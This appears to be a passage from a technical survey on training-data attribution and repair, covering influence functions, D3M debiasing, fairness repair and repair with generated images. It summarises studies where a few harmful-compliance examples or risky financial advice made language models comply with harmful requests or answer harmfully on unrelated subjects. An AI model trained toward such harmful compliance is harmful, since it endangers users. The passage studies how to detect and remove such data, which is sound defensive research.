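Luo and colleagues cite two earlier works as evidence that deleting or upweighting examples chosen by influence has little advantage over doing the same to randomly chosen ones. One of these works, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), supports a somewhat different claim. It mainly tests whether influence functions find the examples one would expect, and it doesn't delete or upweight them.

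Li and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on about 250 examples, 20 of which answered harmful requests. Llama 2 then complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with under 1% after training on harmless examples alone, so the 20 examples as a group were clearly responsible for the increase. For each new harmful request, they checked whether the highest-ranked training example was one of the 20.

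| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Three influence estimates | 0.1% to 7.3% | 10.0% to 21.2% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.7% | 96.0% |

Random picks would be right about 8% of the time, so the influence estimates did no better than chance on Llama 2. Li and colleagues attribute part of the failure to damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian. In a fine-tuned language model, this constant can outweigh the Hessian, which reduces the estimate to a product of the two gradients.

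In another experiment, the models were retrained on only the highest-ranked examples. For recognising emotions and transforming sentences, examples chosen by similarity gave better models than those chosen by influence. For arithmetic, models trained on the examples chosen by any of the methods did about as well as models trained on the full set. This tests whether the chosen examples are enough to learn a task from, but a developer who plans to delete them needs to know whether the model improves without them.

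In July 2026, Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested whether deleting training examples could remove unwanted habits from a language model, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of every question or telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on 25,000 examples, scored each example for each habit with several methods, deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. Deleting these examples was generally no better than deleting random ones, with refusals as the main exception.

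The same methods did work when the behaviour had a known, narrow source. Training on risky financial advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 ordinary ones, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose the examples | Risky examples deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
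| No deletion | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in internal activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each text | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Deleting examples therefore repaired the model, but choosing them with the influence function added little over choosing them at random. The gap between the two was 1.8 points, which could be chance, since each rate comes from 800 answers. Having a language model read and score each example worked best, although it scores the text for a behaviour and does not estimate the effect of removing that text.

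Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of the broad habits before fine-tuning. Its earlier training already included conversations and worked reasoning, and fine-tuning may only have brought out an assistant-like manner it had learned there. In line with this, training on coding problems alone produced many of the same habits. Removing every bold marker from the training responses also failed to reduce bold type in the model's answers. If the cause lies in an earlier stage of training, deleting, relabelling or upweighting the fine-tuning data will not remove it.

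### Where removal and upweighting helped

The successes are clearer with classifiers. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) aimed to repair errors that fall mainly on one group. Their running example is a model that sorts photographs of celebrities into "old" and "young". Old men and young women are overrepresented in the training data, so the model learns to use gender as a clue to age and does badly on old women and young men.

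D3M uses the weights of linear datamodels, which predict a model's output from the list of training examples. Here the output measures how confident the model is in the right class, so a negative weight means that the training example hurts. The method needs a validation set with group labels, but no group labels for the training data:

1. For each group, average the datamodel weights over its validation examples. Call the average for training example i τ(g)ᵢ.
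2. Measure the original model's average loss ℓ(g) on each group.
3. Combine the averages into one score, with more weight on groups that have a higher loss:

   Aᵢ = Σ_g e^(ℓ(g)) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g e^(ℓ(g))

4. Delete every training example with a negative score and retrain.

Suppose there are only two groups, old women with a loss of 1.5 and old men with a loss of 0.5. The old women then have 73% of the weight. A training photograph with an average weight of −0.04 for old women and +0.05 for old men gets a score of −0.016, so the method deletes it even though it helps with old men.

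The table shows accuracy on the group that each model classified worst. Just Train Twice upweights the examples that a first model got wrong. Balancing the groups also changes the examples' weights, but needs a group label for every training example.

| Method | Age | Blond hair | Birds on land or water | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
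| Just Train Twice | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Balanced group weights | 75.6% | 88.4% | 81.2% | 68.4% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

Both removal and upweighting improved results for the worst group on every dataset. D3M did at least as well as balancing, without the extra labels. On the age data, balancing by deletion removed 2.4 times as many examples as D3M. The methods change different examples and use different information, so the table does not show whether removal or upweighting is better in itself.

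When even the validation examples lack group labels, Jain and colleagues look for test examples whose datamodel weights differ most from the rest, and treat them as a group. This raised worst-group accuracy on the age data to 76.0%. A developer could use the same idea to find errors that share a cause before deciding what to delete.

Two differences may explain why removal worked here and not for the language models' habits. The classifiers learned their biases from data that Jain and colleagues could change, whereas the habits may have come from an earlier stage of training. Jain and colleagues also averaged their estimates over 100 models, each trained on half the data, which reduces training noise but takes a lot of computation.

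### Adding, removing and relabelling for fairness

The choice of repair also depends on what the developer can do. In *Add-Remove-or-Relabel*, Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues (2023) designed separate repairs for people with different constraints. Some can change anything. Others must follow rules that forbid deleting or relabelling records, so they need to collect better data. A third group cannot get new data and may be reluctant to delete any of what they have. Outside auditors often see only the model's outputs.

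Richardson and colleagues replace the loss on a test input with a measure of unfairness M, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates on a held-out set. The influence of a training example z on this measure is

−∇M(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The value is positive if extra weight on the example would increase M and negative if it would reduce M. The developer picks the examples with the largest values, adds, removes or relabels data accordingly, and retrains. They can do this once, or repeat it until the gap is small enough or they reach a limit on the number of changes.

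Each method makes only one kind of change, so the repair is easier to explain to a regulator, and a developer can compare actions that make the same number of changes. Richardson and colleagues tested the methods on standard fairness datasets, using several measures of unfairness.

A smaller gap between groups does not always mean fewer errors. If a bank approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, it could close the gap by refusing a third of the applicants it now approves in the first group, without correcting any decisions. A developer who uses fairness scores to repair a model should check the errors in each group as well as the gap.

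### Repair with newly generated images

In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (2026), Chai, Qi and colleagues generate new images instead of changing existing examples. They ask people to interpret saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a test image that affected the prediction. They do not score training examples.

In one case, a classifier mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag in the picture. An annotator marked the bag as the misleading object and a camera as the one the classifier should have used. The system then used an image generator to make pictures of an art studio containing a camera. It kept the images that the classifier classified with the least confidence and that looked least like the misleading objects, added them to the training set and retrained the classifier.

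Chai and colleagues tested this on photographs of 12 kinds of indoor scene and had people annotate 240 images. The original classifier was 86.75% accurate. The table shows its accuracy after they added different numbers of images.

| Images added | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from a search | 86.92% | 84.39% | 85.72% | 84.66% |
| Generated, without selection | 86.91% | 87.57% | 86.44% | 85.25% |
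| Generated, with objects named by a language model | 86.91% | 86.56% | 87.42% | 87.21% |
| Generated and selected | 87.36% | 88.52% | 89.92% | 89.04% |

Adding random images lowered accuracy in three of four cases, while adding the selected images raised it in all four, so more data did not help by itself. The largest gain, 3.17 points, is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the highest of four results.

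People annotated images from the same validation set on which the repair was meant to improve the model's performance. The additions also made the mix of objects in the training set more like that in the validation set. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to these photographs, and a test on scenes from another source would show how much of it carries over.

A developer could combine this approach with attribution by using upweighting scores to decide which pictures to generate, such as sparrows seen from the front on varied backgrounds. Someone would still have to check that the generated birds look like sparrows.

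### New errors and overwritten labels

A small rise in accuracy can hide many changes in individual predictions. Suppose a repaired bird classifier corrects 12 of the old one's errors on 277 test photographs but makes nine new ones. Accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to nine would occur by chance about two times in three. The nine new errors are also worth checking. If most of them are wrens that the model now classifies as sparrows, the repair has moved the boundary between the two species too far.

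Changing labels can also correct one error by making the data false. In Yang, Xu and Yu's loan experiment, on average only about 12 of the 35 labels that the method picked to overturn a wrong decision were wrong. Changing all 35 would therefore make about 23 correct labels false, which could cause errors for other applicants.

Rewriting responses has the same problem. The original answer to the question about Alice explained that she is a fictional character, which is more useful than a stock refusal. In Luo and colleagues' opposite test, the stock responses agree to help but give no answer. Stock responses are enough to measure whether an example can change the model's behaviour, but a developer who wants to keep the dataset needs a proper answer to each question.

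Having a person check the selected examples avoids most of the damage. In the loan experiment, a reliable checker would correct about 12 labels and leave the other 23 alone. The data would be more accurate, but the model might still make the wrong decision about the original applicant, because the estimate was based on changing all 35 labels.
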